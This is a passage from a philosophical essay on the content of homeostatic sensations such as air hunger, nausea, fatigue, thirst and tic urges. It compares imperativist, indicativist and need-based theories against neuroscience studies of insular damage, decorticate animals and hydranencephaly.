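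Chapman, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma*, measured air hunger in three patients with slow-growing tumours in the insular cortex. The patients breathed through a mouthpiece that restricted their breathing, and rated their air hunger as carbon dioxide rose, on a scale from none to the most they could tolerate. For each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide, ratings rose by an average of 11% of the scale in ten healthy people, but by only 2.8% in the patients.

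Every patient was less sensitive than the least sensitive healthy person, so a few extreme results are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups' averages. But the healthy people came from an earlier study and were much younger, averaging 25 years old compared with 41 for the patients. Chapman and colleagues think age is an unlikely explanation, partly because a 57-year-old in another study had a strong response. An earlier study of four people with strokes in the insula also found reduced breathlessness, but those patients were already breathless before the test began, which made the change hard to interpret.

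One of the three patients rated his air hunger at zero. He said he knew that his breathing was not right, but "it did not bother me at all". Since he felt no air hunger, this may have been ordinary knowledge that the mouthpiece was restricting his breathing. His remark is therefore weak evidence that air hunger normally contains both a report and a command, and that he kept the report but lost the command. Better evidence would come from someone who rated their air hunger as severe yet felt no urge to breathe.

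His tumour also extended into the amygdala, so damage to the insula may not have been the only cause. After surgery, one patient regained much of the normal sensitivity, perhaps because the insula on the other side of the brain had taken over. Another became even less sensitive, perhaps because surgeons had removed the last working tissue. Both explanations are reasonable, but because the theory can explain either outcome, these results give it little support.

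The man who had felt no air hunger could not tolerate the test after surgery, and stopped before the researchers added any carbon dioxide. "I cannot breathe, so obviously I am breathless," he said. Klein thinks people infer the state of their bodies from what they feel, but this patient seems to have inferred what he felt from the state of his breathing. If so, ratings of breathlessness may partly reflect what people think they ought to feel. This worry applies less to the 1990 paralysis experiment, because the volunteers did not know when the researchers were changing their carbon dioxide.

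## Nausea, fatigue and sleepiness: feelings with no single command

Klein's theory requires each homeostatic sensation to call for one type of act, whatever caused the sensation. Kononova argues that nausea, fatigue, sleepiness and tickles all fail this requirement. If so, imperativists have trouble matching each of these sensations to one type of act, just as Klein thinks indicativists have trouble matching sensations to one type of cause.

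### Nausea and fullness

Nausea has varied causes. *Sensory signals for nausea* traces most nausea signals to the vagus nerve and the area postrema, a part of the brainstem with direct access to the blood. Motion sickness comes mainly from the balance system.

Responses to nausea also vary with its intensity. Someone who feels slightly sick loses their appetite, and may find even the thought of food unwelcome, but needn't have any urge to vomit, while someone who feels very sick can hardly stop themselves vomiting. Klein explains intensity by priority, but vomiting and not eating are different actions, so they don't differ only in priority.

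Kononova considers "Empty the stomach!" as a command that might cover both, since a person could obey it by vomiting or by eating nothing while the stomach passes its contents on. She rejects this because mild nausea often comes with no urge to vomit. Her objection seems weak, since people might choose the gentler method when the command is less urgent. A better objection is that, according to *Emesis in Rodents*, nausea goes with slower emptying of the stomach, which keeps a toxin from moving further into the gut. A nauseated person who eats nothing therefore doesn't empty their stomach any sooner.

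"Keep food out of your stomach!" works better, and it has the same form as Klein's schema for pain. Not eating is enough to obey it when the priority is low, but when the priority is high, the person also has to get rid of what is already there. Kononova points out that people feel nausea in the stomach area but vomit with the throat, diaphragm and abdominal muscles, and don't aim at the stomach in the way they aim a scratch at an itch. This command helps with that difficulty, because the stomach is a reasonable place to feel a command about keeping food out of it.

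The new command still doesn't easily explain why a seasick passenger goes on retching with nothing left to bring up. Klein could treat this as one of the pointless orders that any evolved system sometimes produces. The new command also doesn't account for what animals learn from nausea. Biologists have reported for at least a century that rats and mice don't vomit, yet mice learn to avoid a flavour if researchers stimulate certain neurons in the area postrema. If those mice feel something like nausea, it can't be the command "Vomit!", though it could be "Don't eat that!" But the mice go on avoiding the flavour after the stimulation ends, so they must have learned something about the food as well.

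People also stop eating when they feel satiety, the comfortable fullness after a meal. If satiety is the command "Stop eating!", its content is very close to that of mild nausea, although satiety is pleasant and nausea is not. In mice, different cells seem to produce the two responses. *A single dorsal vagal complex circuit mediates the aversive and anorectic responses* reports that one group of brainstem neurons helps limit ordinary meals without causing aversion. Neurons in the area postrema had no detectable role in ordinary feeding, but they produced both the aversion and the weight loss caused by GLP-1 drugs. Some of the drop in eating on these drugs may therefore come from something closer to nausea than to fullness, at least in mice.

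An imperativist could instead say that satiety commands nothing. The command "Eat!" has lapsed, leaving a pleasant feeling in the stomach. The imperativist then doesn't have to explain why an order to stop should be enjoyable. This view also fits the mouse results reasonably well. *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis* describes the non-aversive neurons as responding mainly to nutrients, and their activity might end a meal either by cancelling "Eat!" or by adding "Stop!"

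Satiety is harder for Martínez and Barlassina to explain with their command "More of this!" If "this" means the food, satiety would command people to keep eating. "This" would have to mean the fullness itself, which people can prolong by staying seated.

### Fatigue and sleepiness

People with insomnia know that being exhausted is different from being sleepy, but both feelings seem to call for rest. Kononova argues that sleepiness can't be a command to sleep, because nobody can fall asleep at will. People can only lie down, close their eyes and wait. She thinks this leaves an imperativist with three bad options:

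- If fatigue and sleepiness both command rest, they should feel the same.
- If sleepiness commands resting and closing the eyes, it commands two acts.
- If sleepiness commands whatever best prepares a person for sleep, it commands going to bed, avoiding blue light and drinking chamomile tea.

Sleepiness could instead be the command "Go to sleep!", which parents often give their children. In *Imperativism*, Klein argues that people can receive commands they are unable to carry out, and that these still move them to try. His example is pain in a missing hand, which commands its owner to protect a hand that isn't there. Sleep is much easier to achieve, because people can bring it about indirectly, for example by drinking chamomile tea. The command to sleep doesn't include a command to drink the tea, just as an order to be in Paris by noon doesn't include an order to buy a train ticket.

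This also explains why fatigue and sleepiness differ. A person lying wide awake on the sofa has obeyed a command to rest, but not a command to sleep. Oddly, trying hard to obey the command to sleep tends to keep people awake.

For fatigue, the obvious command is "Stop exerting yourself!" It suits tired muscles well, and it is neither too broad nor too narrow. The main rival view is that feelings of effort and fatigue estimate a cost. *When do we experience effort?* describes a popular account on which effort signals the cost of carrying on, which may be energy, possible damage to the body, or the value of whatever else the person could be doing (the opportunity cost). The paper rejects this account, but several recent studies of fatigue bear on it.

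If fatigue makes effort count more heavily against a task, tired people should be especially reluctant to take on demanding tasks. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* found this pattern in a group of people with and without depression. Those who reported more fatigue became less willing to choose mentally demanding options as the demands rose. Fatigue explained their choices better than a diagnosis of depression did, and there was no evidence that fatigue made rewards matter less. These results fit the idea that fatigue adds to the weight of effort, but they also fit the idea that fatigue is a command not to exert oneself, because a harder task would be a greater breach of that command.

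Fatigue depends on more than how hard a task is. *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue* describes an experiment in which 31 people with brain injuries and 17 without did a fairly difficult memory task and a trivial one that mostly involved recognising letters. They rated their fatigue before starting and after each of four blocks. To the researchers' surprise, the two tasks were about equally tiring. Opportunity cost might explain this, since a dull task keeps people from doing something better for just as long as a hard one does. An imperativist could say the tired participants were receiving a command to stop. But if boredom tired them, the fitting command would be "Do something else!" rather than "Rest!"

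Rest doesn't always remove fatigue, either. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* builds on models that divide fatigue into a recoverable and an unrecoverable part. An imperativist can account for the unrecoverable part as a command that stays in force while the person obeys it, like the ache of a sprained ankle.

Overall, the cost account seems to describe fatigue slightly better. Klein's commands don't leave people free to decide whether to act, but tired people often weigh their fatigue against finishing the race and decide to keep going. Runners also override pain, though, which Klein regards as a clear case of a command, so the difference is one of degree.

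### How broad can a command be?

A tickle in the ribs makes people laugh and squirm, one in the throat makes them cough, and one in the nose makes them sneeze. Kononova thinks all tickles feel similar, so an imperativist has to find one command behind all these different acts.

The command "Get rid of whatever is there!" would cover squirming, coughing and sneezing, depending on where the tickle is. It doesn't cover laughing, but perhaps nothing commands the laughter. Klein similarly attributes swearing when one steps on a blister to the unpleasantness of the pain, not its content. The tickle before a sneeze and the tickle of fingers in one's ribs may also have little in common except the name.

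Feeling too cold shows that a command can reasonably leave the method open. A cold person can put on a sweater, light a fire, go indoors or run about. These acts share only their result, but "Warm up!" is still a clear order. If imperativists may use it for cold, they may also use "Go to sleep!" for sleepiness.

Not every feeling of temperature is a command, though. Someone may notice that their left hand is warmer than their right without wanting to do anything about it. Armstrong counted sensations of temperature as perceptions of how warm a part of the body is, which seems right for cases like this. Mower found that the same warmth can also be pleasant or unpleasant, so only feeling *too* hot is a command to cool down.

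There must be some limit on how broad a command can be. Kononova objects that if pain is a command to protect the body, so is nearly everything else. Vomiting protects people from poison, urinating protects the bladder, and coughing protects the airways. Klein applies a similar standard when he rejects his opponents' idea that pain reports a "bodily disturbance". He argues that an itch is a disturbance too, and that such a vague report would be little use. By the same standard, "Protect yourself!" is too vague to be the content of nausea, but "Warm up!" and "Go to sleep!" are specific enough.

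Broader commands also weaken the case for imperativism, which relies on the acts a feeling commands varying less than its causes. The acts that warm a person up are about as varied as the things that make a person cold. An imperativist can group the acts as things that raise body temperature, but an indicativist can likewise group the causes as things that lower it. The signalling argument then gives no reason to prefer a command to a report.

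The urge to urinate fits the idea of a single command very well, with no such broadening. Like itch, it calls for one act, is felt roughly where the act takes place, and is hard to describe without mentioning the act. Unlike itch, it also has one usual cause, a filling bladder, so its fit with the idea doesn't support the view that it is *only* a command.

### Urges without sensations, and tics without urges

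Kononova's doubt about whether breathing needs a command applies here too, since reflexes can control vomiting, coughing and urinating. She adds that people sometimes vomit suddenly without feeling sick first, and often feel sick without any urge to vomit. She cites no study of sudden vomiting without nausea, but if it happens, the reflex doesn't depend on nausea.

The feeling is still useful because it allows some delay. Nausea lets people reach a basin, and a tickle in the throat lets a concertgoer hold a cough until the applause. A command such as "Find a basin!" could explain this, but so could a warning that the reflex is about to start.

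Tourette syndrome lets researchers study urges that serve no obvious bodily need. People with the condition have tics, repeated movements or sounds such as blinking or throat clearing. Most also feel premonitory urges, uncomfortable sensations that often build before a tic and fade after it. *Premonitory urge in tic disorders* (Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 155 studies of these urges. In two small studies, at least three-quarters of participants said a tic relieved the urge, and about 70% thought their tics were voluntary responses to it. The urge to blink looks like the command "Blink!", and relieving it with a tic seems much like scratching an itch.

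But the urge and the bodily sensation don't always go together. Wohlgemuth and colleagues describe a survey of 291 adults in which 53% could not give a location for at least one of their urges, and about 4% felt one outside their body. This partly supports Klein, because it suggests that people can feel pushed to do something specific without a sensation in a particular place, which is what he says of hunger and thirst.

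It is less clear that the urges produce the tics. In another sample of 50 people, only 35% reported urges with all of their tics. In a third study, people recalled first noticing their urges an average of about three years after their tics began. Memories of childhood are not very reliable, but urges that began years after the tics can't explain why the tics started.

*Urge-tic associations in children and adolescents with Tourette syndrome* (Langelage, Verrel and colleagues, 2022) compared urges and tics second by second. The researchers asked 25 people aged 8 to 18 not to hold back their tics while they moved a cursor up and down for five minutes to show how strong their urge was. Two raters then scored the tics from video. Across the group, tics were more likely when the urge was strong. But individually, only 10 to 12 participants showed a positive link, depending on the measure. Another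 11 to 13 showed no significant link, and two had fewer or milder tics when their urge was stronger.

If tics were usually responses to urges, more participants should have shown the link. Langelage and colleagues suggest that urges may be a by-product of tics, developing as people learn to anticipate their tics. The urge would then begin as something like a prediction of the person's own movement. Kononova instead thinks the brain has mistakenly learned to treat the tic as a bodily need.

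Some of the children in the experiment may have been poor at rating their urges, and the camera missed tics in the legs. Nine participants had said beforehand that they didn't have urges, yet as a group their ratings tracked their tics on two of the three measures. Perhaps they had urges they couldn't describe, or could tell that a tic was coming without feeling an urge.

A feeling that predicts an action can also become a reason to act. In one study of 28 people, 57% said that their urges bothered them more than their tics did, and such people may well tic on purpose to get relief. The urge to urinate might develop in a similar way. Babies empty their bladders by reflex long before they can hold their urine, so the feeling of a full bladder could begin as a sign that they are about to urinate and become a command only once they can control it.

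## Primordial emotions: the feelings as one family

The Australian physiologist Derek Denton, who studied thirst and salt hunger, called feelings like these "primordial emotions". He thought a primordial emotion was how an instinct, an inherited pattern of behaviour, feels to the animal. Denton and colleagues list thirst, hunger, air hunger, pain, appetites for particular minerals, the urges to urinate and defecate, the desire for sleep after severe deprivation, and the avoidance of changes in body temperature. They also include sexual arousal and orgasm, so the family is wider than the homeostatic sensations, since sex doesn't return any bodily quantity to a safe range.

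Sensors inside the body set off most of these feelings, whereas rage, fear and envy usually begin with something the animal sees, hears or smells. Denton and colleagues concede that any such classification is partly arbitrary.

Scientists who group these feelings often discuss together whether they share a brain mechanism, whether they were the first conscious experiences to evolve, and whether they inform or command. The answers to these questions are largely independent. Thirst and hunger could share a mechanism even if animals had conscious vision long before they could feel thirsty, and neither fact would show whether thirst means "Drink!" or "You are short of water".

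### A sensation and an intention

Denton and colleagues describe a primordial emotion as a specific sensation and a compelling intention to relieve it through a consummatory act, one that satisfies the need, such as drinking or taking a breath. The sensation becomes "imperious" when severe. A weak primordial emotion may be only a mild distraction, but a strong one can take over a person's whole attention.

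This sounds much like a command, and "imperious" and "imperative" share a Latin root. The intention is to do one type of thing. Severe thirst, for example, makes an animal set on drinking, not on eating or mating. The intention also becomes more compelling as the need grows, much as Klein's commands rise in priority.

But an intention belongs to the person who acts, whereas a person receives a command and may ignore it. A patient who must not drink before an operation can be very thirsty without intending to drink. Klein can say that the patient is disobeying a command. Denton would have to say that the patient's thirst lacks one of its two parts or, more plausibly, that "intention" here means an urge, which the patient feels and resists.

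Denton and colleagues also hold that the sensation generally causes the intention. They suggest that when vertebrates first moved onto dry land, a sensation signalled that the body was drying out, and this caused both the intention to drink and the search for water. On this description, the sensation works as a report, and the intention has content that the animal can satisfy by drinking. Thirst as a whole would then have both indicative and imperative content, but it would not be a pushmi-pullyu representation, because the two kinds of content would belong to separate states.

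Imperativists could accept much of this causal account. They could say that the sensation is the command "Drink!", and that it causes an intention to drink just as other orders cause intentions. They would reject only the idea that the sensation also reports dryness. Denton's evidence can't settle this disagreement, because the sensation and the intention fade together when a thirsty person drinks. As with itch and air hunger, a better test would be to study someone who had the sensation without the urge.

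Colasanti and Critchley, in *Primordial emotions, neural substrates, and sentience*, build on Denton's account but suggest that sentience, the capacity to feel, may link signals that the body is out of balance to "intentions-to-act". A feeling could provide this link as a command, or as a report that the brain is disposed to act on.

### One family, one mechanism?

A. D. Craig, a neuroanatomist who helped broaden the definition of interoception, reached a similar grouping by tracing nerves. In *A new view of pain as a homeostatic emotion* (2003), he argued that pain has its own sensory channels and is not just a pattern of activity in the touch system. He classed it as a "homeostatic emotion", along with itch, hunger, thirst and feelings of temperature.

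Denton and colleagues summarise the pathway Craig proposed. Thin nerve fibres carry signals about the state of the skin, muscles, joints and organs to lamina I, a layer of cells in the spinal cord. The signals continue to the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem, which also receives signals from the internal organs by another route. Signals from lamina I also pass through the thalamus to two areas of the cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate. Craig thinks activity in these areas produces a sensation and a motivation at the same time.

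Denton and colleagues quote this last idea with approval, but it is hard to reconcile with their own claim that the sensation causes the intention. If the same incoming signal produces both in parallel, neither has to cause the other. Craig's version also helps explain how a person could lose the urge but keep the sensation, since damage might affect only one of the two areas.

Brain scans give some support to the idea that these feelings share some later stages of processing. Thirst, hunger and air hunger are all accompanied by activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate, though different feelings activate different parts of the cingulate. However, the body detects each of these needs differently, and none of the signals has to pass through lamina I, so Craig's pathway describes itch and pain better than it describes thirst.

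The insula's role is also disputed. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient of Antonio Damasio's who had lost the insula on both sides of the brain to a viral infection. According to the article, Craig holds that feelings and the sense of self depend on the insula, which would mean this patient should have had neither. But the patient claimed to have a sense of self. When Damasio suggested that the patient's mind might be somebody else's, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place.

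This is good evidence that a person can have a sense of self without an insula, but weaker evidence about homeostatic sensations, because the published exchange includes no questions about hunger or thirst. The finding that patients with insular tumours felt little air hunger suggests that the insula may still contribute to particular feelings.

Imperativism doesn't depend on whether these feelings share a mechanism. The body could issue commands through several unrelated mechanisms, just as orders can arrive by letter or by telephone.

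### Which experiences came first?

Denton and colleagues propose that primordial emotions were the beginning of consciousness. In their account, the earliest vertebrates corrected their internal balance by reflex, as fish in salt water may still do when they drink. As the front of the brain grew, the reflex centres and the brainstem's arousal system became linked to new regions, including the insula and the areas around it. Animals then began to feel that their lives were in danger and could start to plan, for example by walking to a distant water hole they remembered. They regard having a goal and a plan for reaching it as a sign of a mind.

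Some of their evidence comes from scans showing activity in evolutionarily old parts of the brain. When volunteers felt air hunger while breathing extra carbon dioxide, scans showed strong activity in the midbrain, pons, hypothalamus, insula and cingulate. But extra carbon dioxide also drives automatic breathing, which the brainstem controls. When researchers separated air hunger from the effects of carbon dioxide, the insula had the dominant role.

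Thirst raises a similar problem. A higher-resolution scan than those in the original salt-drip study showed activity in the wall of the third ventricle, where the sensors for salty blood are. Drinking sharply reduced activity in the cingulate cortex but left activity around the sensors unchanged. This differs from the recordings in mice, perhaps because a scan can't distinguish thirst neurons from their neighbours. Taken at face value, the scan result means conscious thirst matched activity in the cortex more closely than activity in the older region around the sensors.

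Old brain regions are also active during fear and other emotions that Denton doesn't count as primordial. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, finds substantial evidence that activity in the cortex, the regions beneath it and the cerebellum correlates with consciousness. Activity in an old region therefore doesn't show that the experience is old.

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman thought that consciousness began with perception of the outside world. On his theory, an animal first became conscious when its brain could "create a scene" by sorting what it saw, heard and smelled into categories and combining them. Pigeons can do a lot of this sorting. Hungry pigeons learned to peck at photographs with a person in them to get food, and were right about 80% of the time, whatever the person's age, clothing or pose. Edelman and Giulio Tononi thought the crucial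 change came at roughly the time mammals and birds emerged from reptiles, when new two-way connections linked brain areas that categorise perceptions to areas that store memories of what had been good or bad for the animal.

If Edelman is right, the first land vertebrates could not have felt thirsty. Denton and colleagues reply that an animal's most urgent need is to stay alive, so natural selection would have favoured consciousness of threats from within. This is a reasonable guess about what would have been useful, but a signal can be useful without being conscious. Thirst is also not much use to an animal that can't find water, and finding water requires some perception of its surroundings.

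The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker puts neither need nor perception first. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he argues that an animal has to combine what it needs, where things are and which movements it can make, and that consciousness arises where the upper brainstem brings these together. His example is breathing, which goes on unconsciously until blood gases reach dangerous levels. The animal may then need to clear its airway or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide, so its need for air has to influence where it goes and what it does, and it feels that it is suffocating.

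Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, proposed that midbrain circuits that organise the body's movements gave animals a basic sense of self, and that feelings grew out of these circuits. His theory suits imperativism better than Denton's does, because the push to act would be part of the feeling from the start rather than an effect of a sensation.

Denton and colleagues argue against Panksepp by citing locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the front of the pons leaves a person almost unable to move but fully conscious. The argument is weak because such damage cuts the routes from the brain to the muscles, while the midbrain circuits that Panksepp had in mind can go on working. For the same reason, the volunteers who felt air hunger while paralysed are not a counterexample. Panksepp's later view was closer to Denton's. He placed detectors of bodily needs at the centre of the upper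 brainstem, systems for instinctive emotions around them, and systems for dealing with the outside world at the edge.

### Cats, rats and children without a cortex

If primordial emotions came before most of the cortex evolved, an animal that loses its cortex might still have them. Denton and colleagues describe four cats that Philip Bard and David Rioch studied in the 1930s after removing nearly all of the animals' neocortex, the part of the cortex that expanded most in mammals. One lived for more than two years. When fish was nearby, she sniffed, licked and moved about with her head close to the floor. She did this most when she had gone without food for some time, and not at all after a large meal.

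Her behaviour therefore depended on whether she needed food, as it would if she felt hungry. But her hypothalamus was apparently still working, though some of the tissue around it was not. It could have made her more responsive to smells without making her feel anything. She couldn't tell where a smell came from, and she reached food only by chance unless it was right in front of her. None of the reports describes the cats deliberately seeking food or water. By Denton's own standard, which links a mind to planning, the cats are a poor example of conscious hunger.

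Other animals do better without a cortex. According to Merker, rats without one groom, play, swim and defend themselves, and they do as well as ordinary rats on several learning tests. Females that lose their cortex at birth can later raise pups. Cats that lose theirs in infancy can use vision to choose the correct arm of a maze. These abilities go beyond simple reflexes, but they may not require consciousness, since people can learn things without being aware of them.

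The human evidence comes mostly from hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be. Doctors often classify children with the condition as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children in 1999 and concluded that all four were conscious. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and had preferences in music.

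Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and spent a week with five families at Disney World. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried or arched their backs when displeased. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, apparently because they had learned that kicking would make one.

However, most of these children have some cortex left. Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, explain that the damage probably comes from a blockage in the arteries supplying the front and sides of the brain. The back has a separate blood supply, so part of it usually survives. In the one case where doctors measured the brain's use of glucose, the remaining tissue at the back and front was taking it up, which suggests it was working. A brain damaged before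 birth can also reorganise itself in ways an adult brain can't.

Merker had anticipated part of this objection. The cortex that survives is often visual and rarely auditory, yet the children generally hear better than they see. Ing and colleagues can explain the poor vision, because the damage may cut the pathways to the visual cortex. They don't explain the hearing, which suggests that the brainstem produces the children's responses to sound. But people can respond to sounds they aren't aware of hearing, so these responses don't show that the children hear consciously.

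Reorganisation is also a limited explanation. Coppola, in *What gives rise to human consciousness?*, points out that adult animals behave in much the same way after losing their cortex, although their brains are less able to adapt. In adult humans, however, massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually causes a vegetative state. Merker attributes this to the disruption of brainstem systems that normally receive signals from the cortex. He may be right, but this makes his theory harder to test, since it can explain both the children who respond and the adults who don't.

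*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* criticises Merker for recording impressions of five children without measuring how much cortex they had or testing their senses. It adds that many responses to stimuli are reflexes, which occur even in children with neither a midbrain nor a cortex. This criticism of the evidence is fair, but play that builds from smiling to giggling to great excitement is harder to dismiss as a reflex than a blink or a flinch.

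Very little of this evidence concerns thirst or hunger. Merker and Denton began asking parents whether their children became agitated when a drink was late and calmed down after having it. Denton and colleagues say that some of the answers suggest they did. They also say that sensors in the wall of the third ventricle might instead activate the brainstem's arousal system, making a child restless without thirst.

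They reply that the agitation ends as soon as the child drinks, before the body has absorbed much of the water. Relief from a feeling of thirst would explain this timing, but so would the arousal account, since thirst neurons in mice also quieten early and any arousal they cause should fade with them. It would be more informative to test whether only water brings relief. If milk, a dummy and a cuddle all worked as well as water, the child would probably have been restless and not thirsty. If only water worked, the child's state would have the specific aim that Denton's definition requires, though it might still be unconscious.

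### Solms and the case for the brainstem

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms relies on much of the same evidence to make the broader claim that the most basic form of consciousness is affect, or feeling, and that it arises in the upper brainstem. Removing the part of the brain that produces a function should remove that function. Removing the cortex doesn't put an animal into a coma, but a small injury in or near the parabrachial nuclei can put a human into one.

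Everyone in the debate agrees that consciousness depends on the brainstem, but they disagree about whether the brainstem is enough. Many neuroscientists think it merely keeps the cortex switched on, as a plug supplies power to a lamp but doesn't produce the light. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, makes a related point against Merker by distinguishing being awake from having experiences. Another reply, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), argues that nothing these children and animals do seems to require reflective consciousness. That objection matters less here, because being thirsty doesn't require reflecting on one's thirst.

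Solms answers that people can perceive and learn unconsciously, whereas a feeling that nobody feels makes no sense. That is true by the meaning of the word "feeling", but it doesn't show that a child without a cortex has feelings, because an unconscious state might produce the same smiles and tears. In Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, the philosopher Matthias Michel compares such cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they insist they can't see.

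The philosophers Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor (2025) take a middle position in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. They adopt Denton's idea that primordial emotions came first, but argue that only a basic form of consciousness can do without the cortex. They cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the thalamus woke anaesthetised macaques. The animals responded to pain but could not do tasks that required attention. The experiment shows that the thalamus can switch on a simple kind of wakefulness, but because the macaques still had their cortex, it does not show that such wakefulness can occur without one.

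Newen and Montemayor also consider why survival reactions would need to be conscious. A person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before feeling the pain. The lasting pain is useful because it leads the person to protect the hand while it heals and to learn from a single accident. This explains the value of a lasting signal but not why the signal has to be felt. In mice, the drive to eat also outlasts the firing of hunger neurons, but its duration doesn't show that the mouse is conscious of it.

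Better evidence may come from focused ultrasound, which can stimulate deep parts of the brain through the skull. Michel told Scientific American that he would reconsider if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it while researchers stimulated brain regions below the cortex.

### Damasio: informing and prompting

Antonio Damasio has moved closer to Denton's position. In an earlier book he suggested that emotion probably evolved before consciousness, which Denton and colleagues doubted. The disagreement was partly about words, because Damasio distinguishes emotions, which can be unconscious, from feelings. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) now call homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain the "inaugural" events of consciousness. Bacteria and plants also detect and respond to what happens to them, but without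 a nervous system they can't represent their own condition, so Damasio and Damasio deny that they are conscious.

Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, try to explain how the nerves that serve interoception give rise to such feelings. Myelin insulates many nerve fibres and speeds up their signals, but most interoceptive fibres have little or none. In mammals, about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which links the brain to the heart, lungs and gut, have no myelin. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can affect these fibres along their length. The electrical activity of one fibre may also influence its neighbours, although nobody has yet confirmed this in the interoceptive system. Some of the brain areas involved are also exposed to the blood, as two of the thirst areas are.

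Singer and Damasio conclude that body and nervous system "comingle", and that this produces a continuous, graded representation of the body's state. The anatomy makes it plausible that interoception works differently from vision. But the vagus nerve also constantly carries signals about blood pressure and digestion that people never feel, so fibres without myelin can't be enough to make a signal conscious.

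They also argue that feelings could not guide behaviour unless the organism was conscious of them. Blindsight counts against this, because it shows that unconscious information can guide at least some behaviour.

Damasio and Solms agree that feeling is the foundation of consciousness but disagree about the anatomy. According to Ing and colleagues, Damasio's 2021 book argues that feelings depend on the body, the brainstem, the insula and the cingulate cortex, and that full consciousness also requires images from the back and sides of the cortex. The 2025 paper emphasizes the brainstem more, but it still treats feelings as the basis of subjectivity and holds that "consciousness proper" combines them with perception and thought.

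Damasio's wording suggests both that feelings inform and that they command. Singer and Damasio write that homeostatic feelings "describe" the organism's internal state and convey information about it, "prompting" responses that restore balance. But a report can also prompt action, as a fuel gauge does, so the wording is compatible with indicativism.

Damasio and Damasio go a little further, writing that feelings "suggest" what an organism "should or might do next". Such a suggestion need not be a command, because "You should drink" can be true or false, unlike an order. Their view rules out pure imperativism because it takes feelings to represent how the body is faring, but it doesn't commit them to imperative content. If they took the suggestion to be part of what the feeling means, rather than something people infer from it, homeostatic feelings could be pushmi-pullyu representations.

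## What the feelings have in common: command, report, both, or need

Damasio's wording fits several theories of what homeostatic sensations convey. Philosophers who want a more definite answer usually start from intentionalism, the view that how an experience feels depends on its content. If so, a theory of the content of thirst should explain what thirst moves a person to do, where they feel it, how strong it is and why it is unpleasant.

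### The rival accounts

Indicativism comes mostly from work on pain by philosophers such as George Pitcher, Michael Tye and David Bain. Bain sets out a version in which a pain in the foot represents the foot as disordered, much as a visual experience represents a coin as round. Thirst would similarly represent a shortage of water. A report doesn't itself call for action, so something else has to produce the urge to drink, such as a separate system that matches each report with a suitable motivation.

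Klein's pure imperativism uses only a command that specifies an act, a rank and sometimes a place. In *Imperativism*, written in 2015, he says he knows of no other pure imperativist.

Millikan's favourite examples of pushmi-pullyu representations come from animals. A rabbit that notices a predator thumps the ground, and other rabbits run for cover or freeze. Millikan thinks the thump both reports danger and commands escape. Kononova compares this to a chef shouting "Service!" in an open kitchen, which the waiters take as an order to collect the plates and the customers take as news that their food is coming. If thirst is also a pushmi-pullyu representation, its content is something like "Dehydration; drink water!" Several philosophers, including Hall and Millikan, have favoured this view in passing, but Kononova, who rejects it, seems to be the first to work it out in detail.

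Armstrong separates itch from hunger and thirst. He treats an itch as a sensation with a dislike and an impulse attached, but hunger and thirst as desires alone.

In *How thirst compels*, Fulkerson (2023) argues that thirst motivates people in various flexible ways and that no single mechanism accounts for all of its force. He calls this the aggregation model and expects it to apply to other "sensory motivations".

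Kononova proposes that these feelings represent bodily needs as unmet. The brain infers each need from signs of the body's condition and from urges to act.

The table shows how the accounts explain the four features. It leaves out Fulkerson's model, which deals only with motivation.

| Account | Why it moves us | Where we feel it | How strong it is | Why it is unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicativism | A separate motivation responds to the report | Where the reported condition is | How serious the condition is | We dislike the feeling |
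| Pure imperativism | We accept the body's commands | Where the command directs us to act | The command's rank | A further command |
| Pushmi-pullyu view | The imperative side | Either side | Either side | Left open |
| Armstrong's desires | The feeling is or includes a desire | Where the disturbance is, but nowhere for hunger and thirst | Presumably the strength of the desire | We dislike the feeling |
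| Need theory | Urges, and the need itself | Where the signs of the need are | The strength of the body's commands | The need is unmet |

### Are the causes really more varied than the responses?

Klein's main argument against the view that these feelings are reports is that each has many kinds of cause but calls for one kind of act. Kononova accepts the underlying principle that a state has indicative content if it matches a type of condition and imperative content if it matches a type of act. She denies that the feelings match acts better than conditions.

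Most of the dispute is about pain. Klein cites Henry Beecher's study of more than 200 wounded soldiers in a Second World War field hospital, 32% of whom said they had no pain. In a later study, 37% of 138 emergency patients had felt none at the time of their injury. Klein concludes that pain is too loosely connected to damage to be a report of it.

Kononova points out that Beecher asked the soldiers whether they were in pain "as you lie there", and many wounds hurt only when the person moves. The emergency patients did eventually feel pain, so perhaps the report was just late. The delay is an equal problem for imperativism, since a command to protect a broken leg would be most useful immediately.

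She also thinks the causes of pain have more in common than Klein allows. The body constantly adjusts its posture in response to signs of joint strain, and this doesn't hurt. Pain seems to occur mainly when damage has already happened or is about to.

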